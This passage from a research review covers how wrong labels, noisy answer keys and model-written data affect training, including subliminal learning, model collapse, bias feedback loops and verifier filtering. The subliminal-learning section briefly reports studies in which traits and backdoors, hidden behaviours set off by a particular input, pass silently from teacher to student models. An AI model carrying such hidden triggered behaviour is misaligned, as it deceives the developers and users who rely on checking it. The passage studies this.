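On some tasks, training on wrong model-written solutions worked better than training on correct human-written ones. Chandra and colleagues think this is partly because the model-written text was closer to what the smaller models would write themselves, and so easier to learn from. These results don't support adding wrong facts to a database, where the model needs to learn the numbers themselves.

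Studies that look for a safe percentage of errors are hard to generalise. Sarwar (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, found that models predicting patient outcomes from clinical notes tolerated error rates below 10%, but the errors were mainly misspellings and missing spaces. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, planted wrong answers in fine-tuning data for GPT-4o. They describe the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as dramatic in one part of the paper and insignificant in another, so the paper is weak evidence for any threshold.

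### Wrong answers as rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions that have an answer key. The model tries each question several times, and software rewards the attempts that match the key. If the key is wrong, the software rewards a mistake.

Several studies had nevertheless reported that models learn nearly as well with wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data from one of these studies. Of 20 supposedly wrong answers, eight were right. In some cases the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the software had not recognised the same answer in a different format. These unnoticed labelling errors had made wrong data look harmless.

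Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset and trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on the rest, where every answer key was wrong. The model's accuracy on a standard test was 9.0% lower than with correct keys, and about the same as when the software rewarded only the correct format. When they varied the share of wrong keys, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5% with 10% wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong. With half the keys wrong, none of five modified training methods made up for the drop.

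*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In most of its seven combinations of model and subject, performance with up to 30% of the answer keys wrong stayed close to performance with correct keys. The two studies may disagree more about how to describe the effect than about its size, since many people would call a 1.5% loss "close".

The source of the wrong keys matters too. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong key can earn a reward only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. Training reinforces the mistake if the model makes it often, whereas a question with a wrong key that the model never gives mostly wastes training time. Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from the model's own earlier mistakes, and average rewards in training were 149% higher than with correct keys.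 A dataset labelled by a similar model could have the same problem, because its errors are ones the new model already tends to make.

But when Zhu and Kang replaced every key with a random number, the model still ended up worse than before training. The few rewards may have gone to lucky guesses, with no correct keys to offset them.

Zhu and Kang's best evidence about accidental errors comes from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries that people had written. They corrected 372 of 600 examples, or 62%, and then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the originals. Because 62% is a very high error rate, the size of the loss doesn't carry over to a dataset with few errors.

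### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A dataset can also change a model in unwanted ways even if every entry in it is valid. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the steps of the experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
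2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on those requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

The training data contain no mention of cats, but the student becomes more likely to name them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives this example of a student's reply: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

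*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The researchers gave the teacher a preference for cats by adding a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to its internal values as it ran. Students trained on that teacher's number sequences named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. Removing the vector's direction from the process prevented this effect. The preference therefore seems to slightly shift which numbers the teacher chooses, and the student picks up the same internal direction by learning to reproduce those choices.

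The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. A different model may represent the preference differently, so training on the same numbers may not move it toward that preference. However, later work also found transfer between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects.

Replications confirm the effect, but its size varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and almost none in Ministral. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites studies in which the effect passed on skills and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

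*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights have less reason to worry about it.

In these experiments, researchers gave the teacher a strong trait on purpose. But developers can meet the main condition by accident whenever they use one version of a model to write training data for another. If the first version has an unwanted habit, a reviewer who checks its output entry by entry may find nothing to correct. Testing the trained model for the habit is more likely to reveal it.

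### Useful predictions from imperfect records

Imperfect data can still be useful. Yao and colleagues used their VerifiedLab records to predict the efficiency of solar cells from their recipes. They trained models on 5,422 devices from papers published up to 2023, tuned them on 2,170 from 2024, and tested them once on 858 from 2025. They removed every field that could reveal the efficiency, including the papers' titles, 610 of which contained a percentage that was usually the efficiency.

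Every trained model clearly beat a baseline that always predicted the average efficiency of the training devices. One model also did better with all the recipe fields than with 18 features chosen by experts. The full set includes the layer sequences and concentrations that extractors often get wrong, so even the less reliable parts of the database contained useful information.

However, the baseline was easy to beat. The share of devices with efficiencies above 20% rose from 43.5% in the training data to 65.5% in the test data, so the old average was too low. Yao and colleagues also had no corrected version of the full database to train on, so nobody knows how much the errors reduced accuracy. Because the same pipeline extracted the training and test records, a recipe field that it always misread in the same way could still help to predict efficiency within the database, but the prediction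 might fail for a recipe that a person entered correctly.

This forecast relied on patterns across thousands of devices, where many individual errors cancel out or have little influence. A search for the best device would instead rely on a few extreme records. Suppose, for example, that a database has 1,000 values spread evenly from 10 to 100, and a pipeline mistakenly multiplies ten randomly chosen values by ten.

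| What a team wants to know | Correct data | With ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| Median value | 55 | about 55.5 |
| Average value | 55 | about 60 |
| Errors among the ten largest values | 0 | 10 |

Only 1% of the values are wrong, and the median barely changes, but the ten largest values are all errors. Someone who looks up one material, or asks a language model about an obscure fact, faces a similar risk, because there may be no correct records to outweigh a wrong one. A researcher can check a short list of candidates by reading the ten source papers, which takes an hour or two, far less time than making the materials.

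## What happens when models train on earlier models' output

Training each new model on the previous one's output has two effects that people often confuse. Rare cases disappear because each model learns from a limited sample, even if nothing in the sample is wrong. Errors also pass from one model to the next and may become more common. The distinction matters because keeping old data protects the rare cases but also preserves the old errors.

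### How rare cases vanish

Suppose a team draws 100 values from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 values from the fitted curve, and repeats. The team fits each curve by maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the mean and variance under which the sample is most probable. This method measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. It therefore slightly underestimates the variance:

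expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance = 0.99 × old variance

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%. A few runs with unusually large variance pull this average up, and in the median run only about 13% remains.

The loss is greatest for extreme values. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the mean stays in place and the variance falls to 37%, only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 rounds.

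A formula that corrects the underestimate keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Larger samples help much more. With 10,000 values per round, maximum likelihood preserves 99% of the expected variance after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk and examines how fast the sample must grow from round to round to prevent collapse. It finds that biased estimates require faster growth.

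The same thing happens to words and facts. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents misses it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

### The experiment behind the term "model collapse"

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. They also proved that the variance in the bell-curve example eventually falls to zero, even with the corrected formula.

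Limited samples are only one of the causes they identify. A model may also be too simple to represent the data, or its training procedure may introduce a bias. These errors can add up over several rounds.

For their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which gave a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine rounds.

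Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m's perplexity on real text fell from 115 to 34 after fine-tuning on real text, then rose by about 20 to 28 points after training on generated text. When each round also included a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

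The text deteriorated badly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-round model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repeated phrases made the results worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

The models generated their text with beam search, which probably sped up the narrowing. Beam search compares several continuations and keeps the most probable one, so it favours common wording, whereas ordinary sampling sometimes picks less likely words.

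### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the main experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, each synthetic dataset replaced the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the original data and every later synthetic dataset.

In one experiment, researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When each round's synthetic stories replaced the previous dataset, the loss on test stories rose. When the researchers added the synthetic stories to the existing data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models trained on growing datasets of only synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether models keep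 what was in the starting data and does not measure the quality of that data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the labels. In every round, the current model labels the same inputs, and the researchers add random noise to those labels.

If the new labels replace the old ones, the next model copies the current one and adds a full dose of new noise:

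new weights = old weights + new noise

If the team keeps all the data, round n has n batches of equal size. The old batches together still give the old weights, and only the new batch contains new noise, so the noise counts for 1/n:

new weights = old weights + (new noise) / n

The error measure squares these contributions. Replacing the data therefore gives a total of 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which grows by the same amount every round. Keeping it gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of the error after the first round.

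| Rounds | Replace with a dataset of the same size | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Statisticians already knew part of this result. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites earlier work showing that an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of one from the real data, which matches the second row of the replacement column.

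The proof covers only noise that averages to zero, so it doesn't apply to consistent errors, such as those from an extractor that always misreads the same unit. If every synthetic batch also shifted the weights by the same amount, b, the total shift after 100 rounds would be 99b with the data replaced and about 4.2b with all of it kept. Keeping the data slows the growth, but the shift still has no upper limit, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without bound.

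Keeping all the data also worked less well for images. A face-generating model's error still rose over the rounds, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

### How a small synthetic share can do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied synthetic data with a lasting mismatch. Their main theorem concerns one round of training, in which a fixed share p of the examples is synthetic. These examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far it is from the true one. When there are many more examples than input variables, the test error is approximately

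error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the random noise in the labels, d is the number of input variables and n is the number of examples. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The table uses σ² = 1 and c² = 1, so the mismatch is as large as the noise.

| Examples per input variable | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.011 |
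| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.01001 |

Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that adding more data stops helping. The table confirms this, but it also shows that with 1% synthetic data, this happens only when the error is already tiny.

The theorem counts any data that follow a different rule from the test data as synthetic, whether or not a model wrote them, so a batch of human records with a misread unit would have the same effect. Accurate synthetic data would have a c² near zero and do little harm.

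In an experiment with GPT-2 models and synthetic children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement as the training set grew. The researchers expect improvement to plateau eventually. Small image classifiers reached a plateau, but for language models it remains a prediction from the theory.

They also tested whether larger models are more resistant. When they trained only on synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones with fewer than 10 billion tokens, but worse with more than 30 billion.

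### What the researchers disagree about

These results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions and use different definitions of collapse.

| Study | What happens to old data | How synthetic data differ from real data | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Mostly or entirely replaced | Sampling noise and the model's own flaws | Rare cases vanish, then the output stops resembling the original |
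| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All kept | Noise that averages to zero, in the proof | Error keeps growing from round to round |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Mixed with synthetic data at a fixed share | A lasting mismatch | Error stops falling as the dataset grows |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under some, collapse means that average error rises at all, rises catastrophically, or rises without limit. Others refer to lost variety, vanished rare cases, merged categories, invented content, or a change in how much additional data helps.

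Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, a paper from later in 2025, still found no general definition of collapse.

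Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most pessimistic forecasts assume unrealistic practices, because developers don't discard existing internet data after training a model, and the leading laboratories already have large collections of text from before chatbots became common. They predict that models will lose some rare content, but that average error will not rise catastrophically or without limit. Two of the four authors also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their position is not an independent assessment of it.

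Their case against replacement is strong, but "keep everything" doesn't exactly describe current practice either. Developers train on a selection of the available data, and some, such as JD.com, use mostly synthetic text in one phase of training. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a case closer to current practice, in which all data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample. Test loss seems to stabilise in this case, though they knew of no proof.

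The source of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that train on one another's output. In its theory, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a model with stable sources, but it collapses if its data traces back to a model without them. The synthetic share of a dataset is therefore a poor measure of risk unless the team also knows where the data came from.

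### Experiments with rare words and changing facts

Average error can hide the loss of rare content, so Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, directly counted rare words, defined as those outside the 1,000 most common. Le trained a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model trained on the same amount of text, some from the previous model and some freshly drawn from the book.

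| Data in each round | Rare words left after 12 rounds | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All past data kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

Le replaced the model with random draws from the previous round's word counts to find out how much of this loss came from sampling alone. These draws predicted the share of rare words left to within 0.03 in every round, for all the mixtures with replacement. Almost all the loss in this model therefore came from chance in sampling, the same process by which a small population loses rare genes.

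After ten rounds of training on its own output, OPT-125m kept 59% of rare words, compared with the 33% expected from random draws. Each round started again from Meta's original weights, which already contained knowledge of many rare words.

Schaeffer and colleagues' reassuring calculation covers only the last stage of collapse, when a single outcome remains. They show that the time to reach this stage grows in proportion to the amount of data, so with web-sized datasets it would take trillions of models. Most rare words can disappear much earlier. A standard result in population genetics puts the average time to reach the last stage with 30,000 tokens at no more than about 60,000 rounds, but Le's model had lost four in five rare words after 12 rounds.

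Le then tested facts that change. OPT-125m learned where 2,000 fictional people lived, and 30% of its training text was fresh in each round. Between rounds, each person had a fixed chance of moving to another city. In one version, every round started from Meta's original weights, while in the other, each model started from the previous model's weights.

| Chance of moving per round | Correct, original weights | Outdated, original weights | Correct, inherited weights | Outdated, inherited weights |
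|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on fresh text got 52% to 55% right and gave an outdated answer at most 3% of the time. Inheriting weights helped the models remember facts, including outdated ones.

An outdated city is harder to detect than a missing word because it is a real city in a well-formed sentence, and an old document may support it. This experiment also shows how a model can lose rare knowledge and inherit an error at the same time, because old copies persist while fresh text mentions the new address too rarely.

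### Early signs that ordinary tests miss

Models may lose factual accuracy before their writing gets worse. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which models kept writing fluent, confident text after their factual accuracy had started to fall. The paper's own small fine-tuning test found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text, but it used text from a single round, so it does not test what happens after several.

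Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, looked for an earlier warning in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. Zhang tracked entropy on a fixed set of examples while GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own output, and compared the results with those from training that mixed in 10% real data.

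| Round | Entropy, own output | Perplexity, own output | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

By round 3, the model training on its own output had lost more than a third of its entropy, but its perplexity was still lower than at the start, so a team tracking only perplexity would have seen an improvement. Perplexity then doubled in round 4.

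In five runs with a model trained on children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value a median of two rounds before visible collapse, which Zhang defines as perplexity exceeding five times its best value and staying there. This lead depends on the thresholds. In the GPT-2 run, entropy did not fall below half until round 4, when perplexity had already doubled. With 10% real data, entropy fell below half in round 2, but the model never collapsed. The measure can therefore warn late or give false alarms, and a steady decline in entropy seems more informative than any single threshold.

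Early warning is useful because the damage is harder to repair in later rounds. Zhang briefly retrained models from different rounds of one run with 0.5% real data. Perplexity fell to 57 for the round 4 model, but only to 124 for the round 8 model. Longer retraining with 10% real data brought all the models to between 37 and 41, so the damage was still reversible at that stage.

### Losing the variables that matter

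Collapse can also begin before anyone trains the final model. Scientists with thousands of possible predictors often screen them first, scoring each by how strongly it is related to the label and discarding those with low scores. If a model supplied the labels, screening selects the variables that predict the model's answers, which may not be the ones that predict the real outcome.

In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. In each round, a model produced labels for the next round. They then applied three common screening rules to the labels.

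As the rounds went on, all three rules selected variables that differed more and more from those they had selected with the real labels. Zhang and Chen also trained final models on the selected variables using the real labels, and these models still got worse, so wrong labels in the final training could not be the only cause. Using correct labels in the final training can't restore a relevant variable that a rule has already discarded.

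Keeping all past data helps only if the relevant variables still score higher than the irrelevant ones in the combined data. More data makes each score more precise, so if an irrelevant variable has a higher true score, more data makes it more certain that the wrong variable will be chosen. Keeping real labels for a fixed share of the observations preserves part of the original signal but doesn't make the scores more precise from one round to the next.

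The same could happen with a database of solar cells. If a model filled in missing efficiency values and a team used them to decide which recipe fields were worth extracting, the next version might lack a field for something that affects real devices.

### Deployed models and the AI-written share of the web

There is no publicly documented case of a deployed language model collapsing in this way. The experiments above used small models and repeated the loop on purpose. Deployed models have kept improving on benchmarks while developers have used more synthetic text, which is good evidence against a catastrophic loss of ability so far, but weak evidence about whether models are getting worse at rare words, minor languages or obscure facts. Schaeffer and colleagues consider reduced diversity a problem that is already happening, and think it deserves more attention than predictions that models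 will become useless.

Estimates of how much web text is AI-written depend heavily on what they count. Graphite, a marketing company, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). The detector classed about half of the newest articles as mainly AI-written. Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing, found some AI-written text on 74% of 900,000 new pages from April 2025, but classed only 2.5% of the pages as entirely AI-written. A page that a person drafted and then polished with a chatbot may count in one estimate but not the other.

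Both figures come from detectors, which make mistakes, especially on edited text. They also cover only new pages, while the web as a whole still contains decades of human writing. Filtering and added synthetic text can make the share in a training corpus much smaller or larger than either figure.

### How a model passes on a particular error

Wrong answers spread through a different process from the sampling that makes content disappear. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a model that tags photographs. Some people post pictures online with the model's tags, and others write their own. The developer later collects all the tagged pictures and trains the next model on them. If the first model labels women who are doctors as nurses, its mistakes are now in the training data, where they look like the labels people wrote.

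Suppose a dataset contains pictures of 200 nurses and 100 doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always picks the most likely answer will label every new picture "nurse", because that is right two-thirds of the time. If people correctly label 150 new pictures, two-thirds of them nurses, and the model labels another 150, the share labelled "nurse" in the dataset rises from 67% to 75%. With more such rounds, it approaches 83%. A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" would be wrong more often, but the share would stay at 67%.

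The same mechanism can remove errors when the correct version is already more common. If a third of the sources give a wrong date and the rest give the right one, a model that always picks the most likely answer will repeat the right date. If two-thirds give the wrong date, the model will repeat that date every time, and the correct one will become rarer with each round of training.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose each round adds m examples from people and k from the current model, and training never exaggerates the bias in its data by more than δ. The total increase in bias is then at most

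(m + k) / m × δ

If δ is two percentage points and people supply half of the new examples, the limit is four points. If people supply a tenth, it is 20 points. Without new human examples, the formula gives no limit, which matches the slow but endless growth of a constant bias in the regression example. Keeping old human data and adding new human data are thus different protections. The proof also assumes that the model doesn't influence the examples people supply, which is doubtful if people learn from its answers.

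In the experiments, the bias stayed stable for simple image classification. Gender bias grew in a task that involved identifying who was doing what in a picture, and toxic and repetitive text increased in a language task. Beam search was much less stable than sampling. In the simple image task, retraining on the new data improved accuracy but increased the bias, so a team that checked only accuracy would have approved the change.

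Some developers saw this risk early. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began marking the output of their translation system because they worried about training later versions on it.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

The term "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how a conversion error can get into language models. Scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory method, but the vegetative kind does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the term.

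The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" apparently originated in two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages had two columns, with "vegetative" in one and "electron microscopy" beside it in the other. When someone digitised the papers, the software read across the gap and joined the words.

The phrase later appeared in two papers by Iranian scientists, from 2017 and 2019, this time probably because of a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase.

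To find out which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", the researchers gave several models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 regularly completed them with the phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

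The completions are direct evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase, but the claim that it did so through Common Crawl is an inference. It is also unclear whether the later models learned the phrase from text that earlier models had written or from the same old pages. Some of the 22 papers may have got it from a chatbot and others from a translation.

Repeated sampling would normally remove a phrase this rare. It survived because the scanned papers stayed online, and each new crawl could collect them again. Keeping the original data prevents collapse but also keeps its mistakes. Papers that repeat the phrase also give later models more examples of it.

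A developer could remove the phrase by deleting every document that contains it, but this would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong.

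## What a filter can and cannot do when training repeats

A developer can delete a known wrong phrase, but nobody has a list of the silent errors. Developers therefore rely on a cycle in which the current model generates data, a verifier filters it, and the next model trains on what is left. Most experiments on model collapse left out the filter. When a filter is included, the outcome depends on how many errors it misses and whether it misses the same ones in every round.

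### How good a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a single pass through the cycle. In their theory, a generator gives each example one of two labels, and a share p of the labels is wrong. The filter keeps a share g of the right labels and a share b of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the next model is always right if

p < 1 / (1 + b/g)

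and always wrong if p is above this threshold. The condition is the same as (1 − p) × g > p × b, so it only requires that right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering.

| Filter | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Good | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A filter with many faults can therefore still be good enough. But the theory treats the errors as random label noise, while a real generator's errors depend on the input. A filter could pass this test on average and still fail for one unit convention, if most of the records it keeps for that convention are wrong.

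Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that computes eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. After training on 200,000 examples, the model came within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. When beam search produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the model ranked highest was right in only 19.2%.

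They then trained new models on up to 10 million generated answers. Without a filter, the new model did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. Other filters kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. At 10 million examples, the new model began to beat the generator at a threshold of about 0.65, which means the filter could let through about 54% of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts. But the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%, so the filter seems to have worked better than the theory predicts. One possible reason is that eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, while the theory allows only one wrong label.

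The second experiment used news summaries. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared three ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

- A perfect filter kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Training on the best eighth gave a better model than training on the whole human-written dataset.
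- Llama-2 kept the summaries it found most predictable. The new model beat the generator.
- Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2, kept those it found most predictable. The result was about the same as choosing at random.

A stronger model was therefore a worse filter. Feng and colleagues point out that Llama-2's judgement was more closely related to the text it was filtering, and that it tended to pick summaries that were easy to learn. Llama-2's success doesn't show that a model can improve without outside information, because many of the articles were not in its original fine-tuning data. The perfect filter also needed a human-written summary of every article, which a developer short of human data would not have.

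One of their simulations may indicate what happens over a longer period. With a weak filter, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more. A larger sample reduces random variation, but it probably also teaches the model the filter's mistakes more precisely.

### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of filtering, using linear regression. The true weights are θ*, and the verifier believes they are θc. The current model generates a label y for an input x, and the verifier accepts the pair if

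|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The left side is the distance between the generated label and the one the verifier predicts. The right side is the tolerance, which grows with the size of the input, ‖x‖, and includes an allowance σc for ordinary noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and θ*. Its selectivity depends on r, and a smaller r makes it stricter. The verifier outputs only yes or no, so the model never receives θc directly.

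Even a biased verifier can help at first. A model trained on a few real examples has random error, and the filter removes generated labels that are far from the verifier's estimate. Training on the remaining labels reduces this random error, or variance, but pulls the model toward the verifier's estimate. The model improves if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

Later rounds have less variance to remove, but the filter keeps pulling the model toward θc. Yi and colleagues prove that the model's weights converge to θc if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the distance to θc by at least a constant factor, and the influence of the original real data fades. The filter's selectivity changes only how fast this happens.

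A simpler version of their model estimates a single number, an average. In this invented example, the true average is 10, and each model generates very many values around its current estimate, with a standard deviation of 2. The verifier accepts values in a fixed range, and the average of the accepted values becomes the next estimate.

| Round | Verifier accepts 8 to 16 | Verifier accepts 9 to 15 |
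|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Eventually | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The estimate ends at the midpoint of the range, and the stricter filter only moves it there sooner. Both verifiers would always accept the true value, but they cause an error because they reject more values below 10 than above it. Testing whether a verifier accepts correct records would therefore not detect the error.

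Yi and colleagues show that if a filter rejects only values above a limit, the estimate keeps falling and never settles. Many sensible database rules are one-sided, such as "reject any temperature below zero kelvin". They do no such harm when software applies them once to values from papers. In a closed loop they would push the estimates away from the limit, although very slowly if few values come near it.

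Yi and colleagues also tested filtering on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, and a second network scored its output by how real it looked. The top 10% for each digit went into the next training set. Image quality improved quickly and then levelled off. After 40 rounds, the best generator had a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images (lower is better). Without filtering, the images got much worse.

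The strongest verifier was trained on those 60,000 images, so its choices passed information from real data to the generator. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed. The researchers think the verifier also rejected too many digits of the kinds that were hard to generate, which would reduce variety even as the average image improved.

In the language experiment, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, wrote news summaries for 15 rounds. Each round kept the 12.5% closest to the human-written summaries. Scores rose and then levelled off, while scores without filtering stayed around their starting point. Because the filter used the correct answers, the experiment doesn't test what a biased verifier does to a language model. Scores levelled off even with this filter, so a plateau alone is weak evidence of bias. The clearest test of the theorem is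 a 60-round regression simulation, in which the model settled on the biased verifier's weights.

Even a perfect verifier can only choose from the answers the model generates. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts an answer only if it is within a set distance of the truth. If the model's answers vary widely compared with this tolerance, the verifier selects those whose variation happens to cancel the model's error, and repeated rounds of retraining shrink that error quickly. If the answers hardly vary, the verifier mostly accepts examples the model already got right, and retraining teaches it little.

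A stricter filter leaves fewer examples and isn't always better. Sheen and Zhou found that when training updates only some of a model's weights, as some fine-tuning methods do to save compute, the error can fall and then rise again as the filter gets stricter.

### External filters and self-filters

An external filter applies a rule that does not depend on the model being trained, while a self-filter uses that model's own judgement. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared them on four models that write computer code, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000, and the model trained on them. One version had no filter, and the others used one of these:

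- **Compilation (external)** keeps programs with valid Python syntax.
- **Quality rules (external)** reject programs that are very short or repetitive.
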